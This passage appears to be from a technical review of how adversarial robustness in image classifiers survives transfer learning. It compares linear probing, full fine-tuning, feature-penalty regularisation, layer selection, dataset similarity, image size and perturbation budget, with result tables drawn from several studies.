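Linear probing leaves a robust feature extractor unchanged, but this limits clean accuracy. Full fine-tuning on clean images removes that limit, but it also removes nearly all robustness at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255 in every experiment below that lets the whole network change freely.

The three views explain this differently. If robustness is a property of the extractor, clean fine-tuning destroys it by overwriting the extractor, and keeping the features unchanged should preserve it. If robustness has to come from training on attacked target images, clean fine-tuning fails to produce it because it uses none. If the outcome depends on how stable the source features are on the target images, full fine-tuning should reduce robustness where they were stable and might even increase it where they were not.

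### One robust source, fine-tuned six ways

Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019) ran the clearest side-by-side test in *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*. They moved a ResNet-56, a network designed for CIFAR-sized images, from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget was 8/256, practically the same as 8/255. Each batch of source training held 100 clean images and their PGD-attacked versions, and the loss was the average over the two halves.

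They then updated the last layer, the last block of 18 layers, or all 56 layers on either clean CIFAR-10 images or the same half-and-half mixture. The scores are percentages of test images classified correctly, and robust accuracy is measured under PGD.

| Layers updated | Clean images: clean accuracy | Clean images: robust accuracy | Attacked images: clean accuracy | Attacked images: robust accuracy |
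|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 64.9 | 12.0 | 61.3 | 20.3 |
| Last 18 layers | 84.6 | 12.5 | 81.3 | 39.1 |
| All 56 layers | 91.4 | 0.0 | 82.6 | 41.3 |

For comparison, the same network trained from scratch on the mixture reached 83.9% clean and 36.1% robust accuracy.

Unlike the experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues and of Zhao and Bagchi, this design keeps the source model and the updated layers the same within each row and changes only the fine-tuning images. Fine-tuning on attacked target images instead of clean ones added 8.3 points of robust accuracy when one layer was updated, 26.6 when 18 were and 41.3 when all were. Much of the final robustness comes from the source model when most of the network is frozen, but it depends on the fine-tuning images when every layer is updated.

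After full fine-tuning on clean images, the network had 91.4% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-56 trained from scratch on clean CIFAR-10 images had 92.5% and 0.0%. By these two measures, starting from a robust network gave no benefit.

The middle row is more surprising, because retraining 18 layers on clean images did not lower robust accuracy compared with retraining one, and it raised clean accuracy by almost 20 points. Shafahi and colleagues saw robustness collapse when they retrained too many blocks, and 18 layers may be too few to cause that in this network. But the network also had little robustness to lose, since a model that always gives the same answer scores 10%. The result is therefore weak evidence that retraining a third of a more robust network would preserve its robustness.

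Source models trained on FGSM images did worse. After clean fine-tuning, they kept at most 2.4% robust accuracy under PGD, whichever layers Davchev and colleagues updated.

Full adversarial fine-tuning produced the best model, 5.2 points ahead of adversarial training from scratch. This supports the second view, although fine-tuning from an ordinary source did nearly as well (39.2%).

Full fine-tuning on clean images can erase robustness even when the dataset stays the same. Chen and colleagues adversarially trained networks on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, using three artificial tasks such as predicting how far an image had been rotated. They then fine-tuned every layer on clean, labelled CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy was 0.00% in all three cases, compared with about 50% when they fine-tuned on attacked images. The fine-tuned networks inherited only their first three blocks from the source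 and started the rest from random weights, with a high initial learning rate of 0.1. They therefore had a great deal to relearn, and training on clean images does not reward robustness.

### Misleading scores from attacks on another network

Davchev and colleagues also report scores that look far better, but under black-box attacks. The results above come from white-box attacks, in which the attacker uses the gradients of the model under attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see those gradients, so he computes adversarial examples on a different network and hopes they work on this one too. For that other network, they used a DenseNet-121 with ordinary training on CIFAR-10.

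| Network | Clean | Black-box PGD | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training from scratch | 92.5 | 12.6 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training from scratch | 83.9 | 82.1 | 36.1 |
| Robust source, last layer retrained on clean images | 64.9 | 63.0 | 12.0 |
| Robust source, last 18 layers retrained on clean images | 84.6 | 81.6 | 12.5 |
| Robust source, all layers retrained on clean images | 91.4 | 31.9 | 0.0 |

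Retraining the last 18 layers on clean images leaves the network as robust to black-box attacks as adversarial training from scratch does, but only about a third as robust to white-box attacks. Davchev and colleagues describe the transfer of this defence as almost complete, which matches the black-box result but not the white-box one.

The DenseNet's gradients show which fragile patterns it relies on. An ordinary ResNet trained on the same images relies on many of the same patterns, so the attack also works on it. In the partly retrained network, the frozen lower layers presumably suppress those patterns, so the changed pixels have little more effect than random noise. The network still has its own weaknesses, but an attack designed for the DenseNet doesn't target them.

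A real attacker could also choose a better stand-in than an ordinary DenseNet. Mądry and colleagues showed that attacks computed on another robust network harm a robust model far more than attacks computed on an ordinary one. A model adapted from a public source model is especially exposed, because an attacker can download the same source model, train a new final layer and compute attacks on a network that shares most of its weights with the target.

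Retraining all the layers lowered the black-box score from 81.6% to 31.9%, so the fully fine-tuned network had become vulnerable to attacks built for ordinary networks. This is fairly direct evidence that clean fine-tuning taught it the fragile patterns that the source network had learned to ignore.

### When full fine-tuning beats linear probing

Nern and colleagues compared linear probing and full fine-tuning on the two robust source models whose sensitivity scores they had measured. They also tested a two-stage method, linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. A new final layer starts with random weights, so its early errors can cause large and mostly useless changes to the extractor if both are trained together from the start. Training the final layer first is meant to prevent this.

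All the fine-tuning used clean images. Full fine-tuning started at a learning rate of 0.001 and lasted between 5 and 20 epochs, so it was fairly gentle. These are the results on CIFAR-10. The sensitivity score measures how far attacks can move the features after transfer.

| Source and budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Sensitivity score | Rise in loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
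| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Linear probing | 70.9 | 42.2 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 94.2 | 3.9 | 8.93 | 8.7 |
| | Probing, then full fine-tuning | 93.9 | 1.4 | 6.44 | 14.1 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Linear probing | 92.4 | 15.8 | 15.7 | 4.14 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 98.6 | 38.4 | 12.6 | 4.39 |
| | Probing, then full fine-tuning | 98.5 | 44.5 | 9.8 | 3.18 |

With the CIFAR-100 source, full fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by 23 points and lowered robust accuracy by 38 points. The sensitivity score explains most of this, since attacks could move the features nine times as far after fine-tuning as before. The clean loss rewards any pattern that helps separate the classes, even one that a small change to the pixels can reverse, and has no term that keeps the features stable.

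A change in the scale of the features could explain part of the ninefold rise. Multiplying the score by the length of the longest weight row corrects for scale, and this product still rises from 4.3 to 11.7.

The same correction explains why the two-stage method ended with even lower robust accuracy than plain full fine-tuning, although it moved the score less (6.44 against 8.93). Its final layer kept the large weights it had learned during probing, with a longest row of 4.42 compared with 1.31 for full fine-tuning. A given shift in the features could therefore move the logits more than three times as far. Multiplying the two-stage method's score by its longest row gives 28.5.

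With the ImageNet source, the order reversed. Linear probing was the least robust method and the two-stage method the most robust. The ImageNet features were already unstable on CIFAR-10, probably because the enlarged images look so unlike ImageNet photographs, and linear probing could not correct this because it keeps the extractor frozen. Full fine-tuning adapted the extractor to the new images and lowered the score, although it used only clean images.

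The other target datasets mostly follow this pattern. On Fashion-MNIST, the ImageNet features were so unstable that linear probing had 0% robust accuracy. Full fine-tuning lowered the score from 53.2 to 9.0 and reached 63.5% robust accuracy, while the two-stage method lowered it to 5.1 and reached 73.9%. On Intel Image, where the ImageNet features were stable from the start, all three methods had robust accuracy between 85.3% and 85.9%. The CIFAR-100 features were also stable on Intel Image, but full fine-tuning cut their robust accuracy from 56.8% to 7.5%.

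Those two Intel Image results show how much the attack budget matters. Both sources had stable features to lose, but Nern and colleagues attacked the ImageNet models at 1/255, an eighth of the other budget. A model can lose much of its stability and still classify images correctly at that level. The reversal on CIFAR-10 is good evidence that freezing unstable features is a mistake, but it doesn't show that full fine-tuning on clean images would preserve useful robustness at 8/255.

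### Learning without forgetting

If clean fine-tuning harms robustness by changing stable features, one remedy is to fine-tune the network while penalising changes in its features. Shafahi and colleagues did this by adapting learning without forgetting, a method Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem developed to teach a network a new task without losing an old one. The original method keeps the network's outputs close to what they were. Shafahi and colleagues kept the features close instead, because they had found in earlier experiments that the robustness was in the features.

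Let $h_0$ be the source model's feature extractor, which stays fixed, and $h_\theta$ the copy that fine-tuning updates. With $w$ for the weights of the final layer, the training problem is

$$\min_{w,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(w, h_\theta(x), y\big)+\lambda\,\|h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\|_2\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on a clean target image. The second penalizes changes to the features: it is the distance between the image's new and old features, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives plain full fine-tuning, while a very large $\lambda$ keeps the features almost fixed, so the method approaches linear probing.

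Training has two stages of 10,000 steps each. The first updates only the final layer, and the second updates all the weights except those of the batch normalisation layers. The method takes little compute because it needs no attacks and because the old features of every target image can be computed once and stored. Training usually includes randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images, but Shafahi and colleagues left these out because the stored features would have been wrong for them. The robust network's features for such a copy lay an average distance of about 5.5 from those for the original.

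It is not obvious that the penalty should preserve robustness, because it applies only to clean images. The triangle inequality splits the shift that an attack causes in the new features into three parts:

$$\|h_\theta(x+\delta)-h_\theta(x)\|\le\|h_\theta(x+\delta)-h_0(x+\delta)\|+\|h_0(x+\delta)-h_0(x)\|+\|h_0(x)-h_\theta(x)\| .$$

The penalty keeps the last part small. The middle part is small if the source features are stable on the target images. But training never measures the first part, which is the difference between the two extractors on an attacked image. The new extractor could match the old one on every clean image and still differ from it on attacked ones. Robust CLIP's training loss avoids this problem by comparing features on attacked images, which requires computing attacks.

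The penalty worked reasonably well. Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned their robust CIFAR-100 network on clean CIFAR-10 images with six values of $\lambda$ and measured robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255.

| Method | λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New final layer only, ordinary source | – | 83.05 | 0.00 |
| New final layer only, robust source | – | 72.05 | 17.70 |
| Full fine-tuning with feature penalty, robust source | 0.1 | 73.39 | 18.62 |
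| | 0.01 | 77.73 | 17.55 |
| | 0.005 | 79.35 | 17.61 |
| | 0.0025 | 81.90 | 15.42 |
| | 0.001 | 86.15 | 4.70 |
| | 0.0000001 | 89.07 | 0.61 |

The last row is almost plain full fine-tuning, and its result is consistent with those of the other two groups. When models were transferred from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning on clean images left robust accuracy at 0.0%, 0.61% and 3.9% in the three studies, although their linear probing results differed widely (12.0%, 17.7% and 42.2%).

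The best compromise is $\lambda=0.005$, where clean accuracy is 7.3 points higher than with a frozen extractor and robust accuracy is the same to within sampling error. This recovers two thirds of the clean accuracy lost by choosing the robust source over the ordinary one. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.0025 recovers nearly all of it but reduces robust accuracy by a further 2.2 points. At $\lambda=0.1$, robust accuracy is slightly higher than with the frozen extractor. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this partly to a better classifier overall, since clean accuracy rose too.

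The results support the first view's claim that the robustness is in the features and survives if they do. They also show that the penalty can only keep the robustness the source model had on CIFAR-10, which was about 18%. Direct adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reached 87.25% clean and 45.84% robust accuracy, better on both measures than every row of the table except the last. That row has higher clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

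Shafahi and colleagues repeated the experiment with CIFAR-100 split into two sets of 50 classes, one as source and the other as target. With $\lambda=0.01$, clean accuracy rose from 58.48% for a frozen extractor to 63.32%, while robust accuracy hardly changed (15.86% and 15.68%). The best $\lambda$ depends on the target. At 0.005, which worked best for CIFAR-10, robust accuracy in the split test fell to 10.52%.

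They also used the method without changing datasets, fine-tuning the robust CIFAR-100 network on clean CIFAR-100 images. With $\lambda=0.0001$, clean accuracy rose from 59.87% to 61.38% and robust accuracy from 22.76% to 23.95%. Even at $\lambda=0.00001$ the network kept 21.83% robust accuracy, whereas a penalty a hundred times larger had preserved only 4.70% in the move to CIFAR-10. A network that already classifies the images has little to learn, so training on the clean loss changes its features less. This would also explain why Chen and colleagues lost all robustness on a single dataset, where most of the pressure to change the features came from new labels and randomly initialised blocks. The loss of robustness seems to depend on how much the network has to relearn, which is usually a lot when the dataset changes.

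Penalising changes in logits instead of features may preserve more clean accuracy. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studies a related kind of forgetting, which occurs when a model learns to resist one type of attack after another. Fine-tuning on the new attack alone usually made the model lose its robustness to the previous one quickly. Penalties on the features and on the logits gave similar robustness, but the feature penalty reduced clean accuracy more. However, a logit penalty is harder to apply between datasets, because the source and target have different labels.

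### Which layers can change

Another way to limit the loss of robustness is to update only part of the network. The usual advice is to retrain the later layers and freeze the earlier ones, but retraining even just the last layer can reduce robustness. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) retrained only the linear classifier of robust networks on clean images. Clean accuracy improved noticeably, but robust accuracy fell by more. Shafahi and colleagues had found no such loss, while Xing and colleagues had found a drop of several points.

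Nor are late layers generally safer than early ones. *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (2023) introduces a way to measure how much the robustness of an adversarially trained network depends on each layer. If $R(\theta)$ is the network's average loss under attack and $\theta_i$ the weights of layer $i$, the measure is

$$\mathrm{MRC}_i=\max_{\|\Delta\theta_i\|_2\le 0.1\|\theta_i\|_2}\big[R(\theta+\Delta\theta_i)-R(\theta)\big],$$

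the worst rise in that loss that anyone could cause by changing the layer's weights by up to 10% of their overall length. It follows directly that clean fine-tuning of the layer, within that 10%, can't raise the loss under attack by more than this amount. To save time, the method estimates the measure with attacked images computed once on the original network, so the figure it actually uses is an approximation.

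The method then fine-tunes only the layer with the lowest value, on clean images. It tries weights on the straight line between the old and new ones, and picks those with the best clean accuracy while keeping robust accuracy at most 0.1 points below the original. It does this instead of enforcing the 10% limit. Clean accuracy rose by about two points with no loss of robustness.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the layer that could safely change was in the second of the network's four stages. Fine-tuning a layer in the last stage gave the worst trade-off. Freezing everything except the last layers may therefore leave the wrong layers trainable. But these experiments used only CIFAR-10, where the network needed only small improvements, so they don't show whether a single non-critical layer could learn a new set of classes.

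#### Seven methods on an ordinary source

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) compared 231 fine-tuned models in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, the broadest comparison of which weights to update. Their source model was a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million images and 21,843 classes. It had only ordinary training, so fine-tuning had no adversarially trained robustness to destroy. Li and colleagues left adversarially trained models to future work.

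They fine-tuned the transformer on clean images in seven ways, and measured its robustness throughout training with a 15-step PGD attack at 1/255. For each method, they plotted the clean and robust accuracy of every checkpoint, kept the checkpoints that no other beat on both measures, and computed the area under the curve through those points. A larger area means a better trade-off. The table also lists the share of weights that each method trains, taken from Li and colleagues' supplement. Compacter is a compressed form of adapter, and (IA)³ learns factors that rescale the signals inside the network.

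| Method | Weights trained | Area, CIFAR-10 | Area, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias tuning | 0.13% | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| LoRA | 1.19% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Adapter | 2.03% | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Compacter | 0.07% | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| (IA)³ | 0.07% | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.01% | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Bias tuning did best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with areas 81.5% and 75% above the average. Compacter did best on harder targets such as Caltech256. The number of trained weights doesn't by itself determine how well a method does, since methods that train very few are among both the best and the worst.

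Linear probing came last, although it had kept the most robustness in the transfers from robust CIFAR-100 models. These results are consistent because freezing an extractor preserves whatever stability it already has, and an ordinary extractor has little. Bias tuning may or may not also be the best choice for a robust source, which would have far more robustness to lose.

Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why updating more weights should make a model more fragile. Their simplified classifier adds up $d$ weak features with equal weights of $1/d$. Each feature has variance 1 and an average of $\eta$ for one class and $-\eta$ for the other. Fine-tuning adds another $1/d$ to $k$ of the weights. They derive that 99% accuracy requires

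$$\eta\ge\frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}} ,$$

so a classifier that updates more weights could manage with weaker features, which are easier to reverse.

The derivation mistakenly treats the $k$ updates as $k$ new, independent features, but they only change the weights of features already in the sum. When $k=d$, fine-tuning doubles every weight, which leaves every decision the same, so the requirement stays at $2.33/\sqrt d$ instead of falling to $2.33/\sqrt{2d}$. The measurements don't depend on this argument, but they lose their theoretical support.

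Their most useful finding for transfer is that robust accuracy on Caltech256 rose to about 25% by step 400, then fell to about 10% as training continued. Clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Stopping early might therefore also preserve some robustness when fine-tuning a robust source model, but Davchev and colleagues and Nern and colleagues report results only for their finished models.

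If an ordinary model can reach 25% robust accuracy at 1/255 on a 256-class problem, some of the 38.4% that Nern and colleagues found after fully fine-tuning a robust ImageNet model on CIFAR-10 may not come from the source model's robustness. Fine-tuning an ordinary ImageNet model in the same way would show how much.

#### A parallel from corrupted images

Full fine-tuning can also erase robustness to non-adversarial corruptions such as noise, blur and snow. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, fully fine-tuned ImageNet models on clean CIFAR-10 images. Two ResNet-50s that had learned to withstand corruptions on ImageNet then did no better than an ordinary ResNet-50 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The robust networks did keep an advantage after full fine-tuning for object detection and pixel-by-pixel image labelling.

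Yamada and Otani also varied the learning rate on those two tasks. Networks trained with smaller rates lost a smaller share of their performance when the images were corrupted, but performed worse on clean images. A low learning rate thus acts much like the feature penalty of Shafahi and colleagues, keeping the network close to its source but making it fit the target less well.

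## How dataset similarity, image size and perturbation budget affect transfer

Studies disagree about which source dataset preserves more robustness on CIFAR-10. Each of the four results below comes from a robust source model with a new final layer trained on clean CIFAR-10 images.

| Study | Source | Network's input size | Budget | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 32×32 | 8/255 | 17.70 |
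| | ImageNet | 224×224 | 5/255 | 22.66 |
| Nern and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 32×32 | 8/255 | 42.2 |
| | ImageNet | 256×256 | 1/255 | 16 |

ImageNet looks like the better source dataset in one study and the worse one in the other, but neither study isolates the effect of the source, because image size and perturbation budget change with it. Robustness may transfer unevenly because some target images resemble the source images more than others, because enlarging small images gives the attacker more pixels to change, or because some attacks have a smaller budget.

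### Similar classes and similar images

Two datasets can be similar in their classes or in how their images look. To change only the classes, Shafahi and colleagues randomly split CIFAR-100 into two sets of 50 classes. They trained a network on one set, froze its feature extractor and trained new final layers on clean images, one for the same 50 classes and one for the other 50. The image size, the number of classes and the perturbation budget of 8/255 stayed the same.

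| Target classes | Source model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 50 | Ordinary | 80.20 | 0.00 |
| | Robust | 64.96 | 25.16 |
| Other 50 | Ordinary | 71.44 | 0.00 |
| | Robust | 58.48 | 15.86 |

The robust source model lost 10% of its clean accuracy and 37% of its robust accuracy when transferred to new classes, even though all the images came from the same collection. The classes were randomly split only once, so one set may be harder than the other.

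Shafahi and colleagues average the two robust rows, which gives 61.72% clean and 20.51% robust accuracy. They say that this matches adversarial training on all of CIFAR-100 (59.87% and 22.76%) without any adversarial training on the target. The comparison unfairly favors transfer, because choosing among 50 labels is easier than among 100. Half of the average also comes from classes that the source model was adversarially trained on.

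They conclude that robustness transfers better between similar datasets. The results support this after subtracting what a constant answer would score, which is 2% with 50 classes and 10% on CIFAR-10. On this measure, the move to the other 50 classes kept 60% of the robust accuracy, and the move from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 kept 35%. Without the subtraction, the order reverses, with 63% and 78% kept.

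Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 classes related to CIFAR-10 from Downsampled ImageNet, adversarially trained a Wide ResNet on the rest, and fine-tuned it adversarially on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 1.04 points lower than that of the same kind of network trained on all 1,000 classes. They conclude that the benefit comes from training on more natural images, whether or not these show CIFAR-10 objects.

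Removing the classes also removed about 15% of the source images, so the related classes may account for less than the full 1.04-point difference. But this was a quick check with one network of each kind, both much narrower than the main model, and the difference is only about twice the sampling error of a single score.

The one-point loss here doesn't contradict the nine-point loss in the split of CIFAR-100. Hendrycks and colleagues updated the whole network on adversarial CIFAR-10 images, so it could learn from them what it would have learned from the missing classes. Shafahi and colleagues froze an extractor trained on only 50 classes and 25,000 images. Related classes probably matter most when the source dataset is small and the extractor is frozen.

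Nern and colleagues kept the CIFAR-100 classes but changed the look of the images by corrupting them with noise or with zoom blur, which overlays slightly enlarged copies of a picture. They then trained new final layers for their robust CIFAR-100 model on the corrupted images. In this table, "clean accuracy" means accuracy on corrupted images without an attack, and the perturbation budget is 8/255 throughout.

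| Images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-100 | 67.3 | 46.8 | 0.835 |
| Noise, level 1 | 66.5 | 44.5 | 0.892 |
| Noise, level 2 | 65.3 | 43.3 | 0.915 |
| Noise, level 5 | 63.6 | 40.9 | 0.949 |
| Blur, level 1 | 65.4 | 41.2 | 1.001 |
| Blur, level 2 | 65.7 | 40.3 | 1.031 |
| Blur, level 5 | 63.9 | 35.5 | 1.195 |

The strongest noise and the strongest blur lowered clean accuracy by similar amounts, 3.7 and 3.4 points. Robust accuracy fell by 5.9 points with noise and 11.3 with blur. The sensitivity score also rose more with blur, as expected if feature stability determines robust accuracy. The score rose at every step in both series, though each increase was small.

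Even the strongest blur raised the score by only 43%. The ImageNet source's score was twelve times as high on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, so a moderate change in how the images look can't explain that transfer.

### From ten classes to a hundred

Most transfers go from a more varied dataset to a simpler one. Shafahi and colleagues also tried the opposite direction, training a new final layer for CIFAR-100 on their robust CIFAR-10 network. The resulting model reached 41.59% clean accuracy, with robust accuracy of 11.63% under PGD-20 at 8/255 and 9.68% under CW-20.

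Whether transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 preserves less robustness than the reverse depends on the baseline. The transferred model's PGD score is 25% of the source model's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 78% in the reverse direction. But it is 51% of the score from adversarial training on the target dataset, compared with 39% in the reverse direction. The two baselines rank the directions differently because CIFAR-10 is the easier dataset.

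The loss in clean accuracy is clearer. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a new final layer reached 49.66% on CIFAR-100, 29 points below an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-100. The robust network scored another 8 points lower. Most of the loss therefore comes from using features learned for ten classes rather than from adversarial training.

Wünsch tested five networks and reports that two thirds of robustness transfers in the same direction, which looks much better. However, he measures robustness as the median smallest perturbation that fools the model, and this median covers only the images that the model classifies correctly before any attack.

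To see why this matters, let $p^*$ be the smallest successful perturbation for an image. Then

$$\text{robust accuracy at } \varepsilon \;=\; \text{clean accuracy}\times\Pr\big(p^*>\varepsilon \mid \text{correct without attack}\big).$$

When the budget equals the median, the last factor is about one half, so robust accuracy is about half the clean accuracy. The final column below gives robust accuracies calculated this way from Wünsch's results for a new final layer. His perturbations are fractions of the pixel range, so 0.028 is about 7/255.

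| Network | Median on CIFAR-10 | Median on CIFAR-100 | Share kept | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Robust accuracy at the CIFAR-100 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.027 | 0.015 | 56% | 18.4 | 9.2 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.029 | 0.018 | 62% | 19.7 | 9.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 69% | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0.028 | 0.025 | 89% | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 100% | 10.5 | 5.3 |

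The last network kept its full median, so the transfer was completely successful by that measure, but the network classified only 10.5% of clean images correctly. Its robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 10.5% at any budget. The same kind of network adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 had a lower median, 0.018, but its clean accuracy was 52.8%, which implies a robust accuracy of about 26% at 0.018.

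The three networks with the lowest clean accuracy kept the largest shares of their medians. A model that recognises few images probably recognises the easiest ones, which are likely to be the hardest to attack. Wünsch left out misclassified images because counting them as zero would pull down the median of any inaccurate model, but he acknowledges that leaving them out can make such models look more robust than they are. Reporting robust accuracy over all test images at several budgets would avoid both problems.

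The 10.5% is also weak evidence that the features were useless, because something probably went wrong in Wünsch's training on clean images. When he trained the final layer of the same network on attacked CIFAR-100 images, clean accuracy was 45.3% and the median was 0.022, or about 23% robust accuracy at that budget. Shafahi and colleagues had also reached 41.59% on a very similar network with clean images. Wünsch took his training settings from earlier work because tuning them would have needed too much computing time.

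The median does not show how much of that 23% came from the source either. Wünsch also reset all five blocks of the network, so that it kept nothing from the source, and trained it on attacked images for the same 30 epochs. The median was again 0.022, and clean accuracy was 41.6%.

### Image size

Nern and colleagues tested how much enlarging CIFAR images for an ImageNet model affects transfer. They resized CIFAR-10 images to three sizes and trained a new final layer on their robust ImageNet model for each size. The perturbation budget was 1/255.

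| Image size | Pixels per original pixel | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of correct answers kept | Sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256×256 | 64 | 92 | 16 | 17% | 15.7 |
| 128×128 | 16 | 86 | 57 | 66% | 12.7 |
| 64×64 | 4 | 64 | 48 | 75% | 8.2 |

When images were enlarged less, the model kept a larger share of its correct answers under attack. But it recognised fewer images without an attack, presumably because the objects were much smaller than those in its training images. Of the three sizes, 128×128 gave the best robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by only 6 points.

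Enlarging an image helps the attacker because it turns each pixel into several that the attacker can change separately. Suppose one original pixel becomes a block of $k$ pixels, and part of the network takes their weighted sum, with weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$. An attacker who can only change the original pixel shifts all the copies together and moves the sum by at most $\varepsilon\,|\sum_j w_j|$. An attacker who can change each copy separately moves it by up to $\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|$, which is never smaller. For example, if the weights are 3, −3, 2 and −1, the limits are $\varepsilon$ and $9\varepsilon$. Filters that detect fine edges have neighbouring weights with opposite signs, as in this example. The copies in an enlarged image are nearly equal, so such a filter responds weakly to the image but strongly to the attack.

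The most direct evidence comes from a different task, judging whether an image comes from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) tested systems that do this after enlarging each image from 32×32 to 384×384, which turns one pixel into 144. Attacks on the original images were less effective than attacks on the enlarged versions.

Networks trained on larger images show a similar effect. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) describes a test in which a ResNet-18 was trained on ImageNet pictures of dogs and churches resized to 64, 128 and 320 pixels across. The network was more vulnerable when trained at the higher resolutions. The images' intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary, hardly changed with size. The larger images thus gave the attacker more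 pixels to change while adding little information for the classifier.

For small budgets, the loss gradient gives the size of this advantage. An attacker who moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction raises the loss by about

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1=\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right| ,$$

and enlarging the image adds terms to the sum. The terms may also get smaller, so the total need not grow in proportion to the number of pixels. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) measured this sum in networks trained on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to various sizes, and found that it had a nearly linear relation to how vulnerable the networks were.

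Higher resolution can also improve robustness. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), the robust accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose with test image size up to a peak at 256×256, even though the paper argues that a fixed per-pixel budget makes attacks at least as strong when images have more pixels. Larger versions of real photographs contain more detail, which can outweigh the attacker's advantage, but enlarging a CIFAR image adds pixels without adding detail.

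Image size doesn't explain everything in the test by Nern and colleagues either. At 64×64, the attacker had a sixteenth as many pixels to change as in a 256×256 ImageNet photograph, but the sensitivity score was still more than six times as high (8.2 against 1.27). They take this as a sign that the datasets also differ in ways unrelated to size.

The two explanations are hard to separate in their other target datasets. With the ImageNet source, Intel Image had the lowest score and Fashion-MNIST the highest. The original images are 150 pixels wide in Intel Image, 32 in CIFAR-10 and 28 in Fashion-MNIST, so the score rises with the amount of enlargement. But Fashion-MNIST is also the only greyscale dataset of the three and the least like ImageNet. With the CIFAR-100 source, which takes 32×32 images, Fashion-MNIST still had twice the score of CIFAR-10, so at least part of the difference comes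 from the images themselves.

If a system receives 32×32 files and enlarges them itself, an attacker who can only alter the files can't separately change the copies of a pixel that enlarging creates. A test that attacks the enlarged image therefore underestimates the system's robustness to this attacker.

### Perturbation budget

A model's robust accuracy cannot rise as the perturbation budget grows, because an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can still make every change allowed at 1/255, but how fast it falls varies. The table shows the results Nern and colleagues got as they raised the budget for their transfers from CIFAR-100.

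| Target | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.9 | 42.2 | 18.4 | 6.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84 | 56.2 | 28.5 | 13.1 |
| Intel Image | 78.5 | 56.8 | 31.4 | 13.4 |

On CIFAR-10, three successive increases of 8/255 in the perturbation budget lowered the score by 29, 24 and 12 points. No fixed factor converts a score at one budget into a score at another. The ranking of the models can also change with the budget. The Fashion-MNIST model was 5.5 points ahead of the Intel Image model without an attack and 2.9 points behind it at 16/255.

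Results at 1/255, 5/255 and 8/255 therefore shouldn't be ranked together. The transfer from CIFAR-100 by Shafahi and colleagues scored 17.70% at 8/255 but might score 20% or 30% at 5/255, so its lower score doesn't show that ImageNet is the better source. They chose the smaller budget for ImageNet because robust ImageNet models can't withstand perturbations as large as robust CIFAR models can.

Models tested at different budgets can be ranked only if the model with the higher score was also tested at the larger budget. Shafahi and colleagues measured 22.66% with their ImageNet source at 5/255, while Nern and colleagues measured 16% with theirs at 1/255. If the attacks were otherwise alike, the first model is more robust at every budget from 1/255 to 5/255. This conclusion is uncertain because Shafahi and colleagues do not make clear whether their attack changed the original CIFAR image or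 the enlarged one.

The same per-pixel budget $\varepsilon$ also allows a larger total change in a larger image. An attacker can move an image with $n$ colour values by a Euclidean distance of at most $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, which is about 1.74 for both a 32×32 image at 8/255 and a 256×256 image at 1/255. The two budgets that Nern and colleagues used therefore differ by a factor of eight per pixel but allow exactly the same total distance. They lowered the budget for the ImageNet source because resizing creates blocks of identical pixels.

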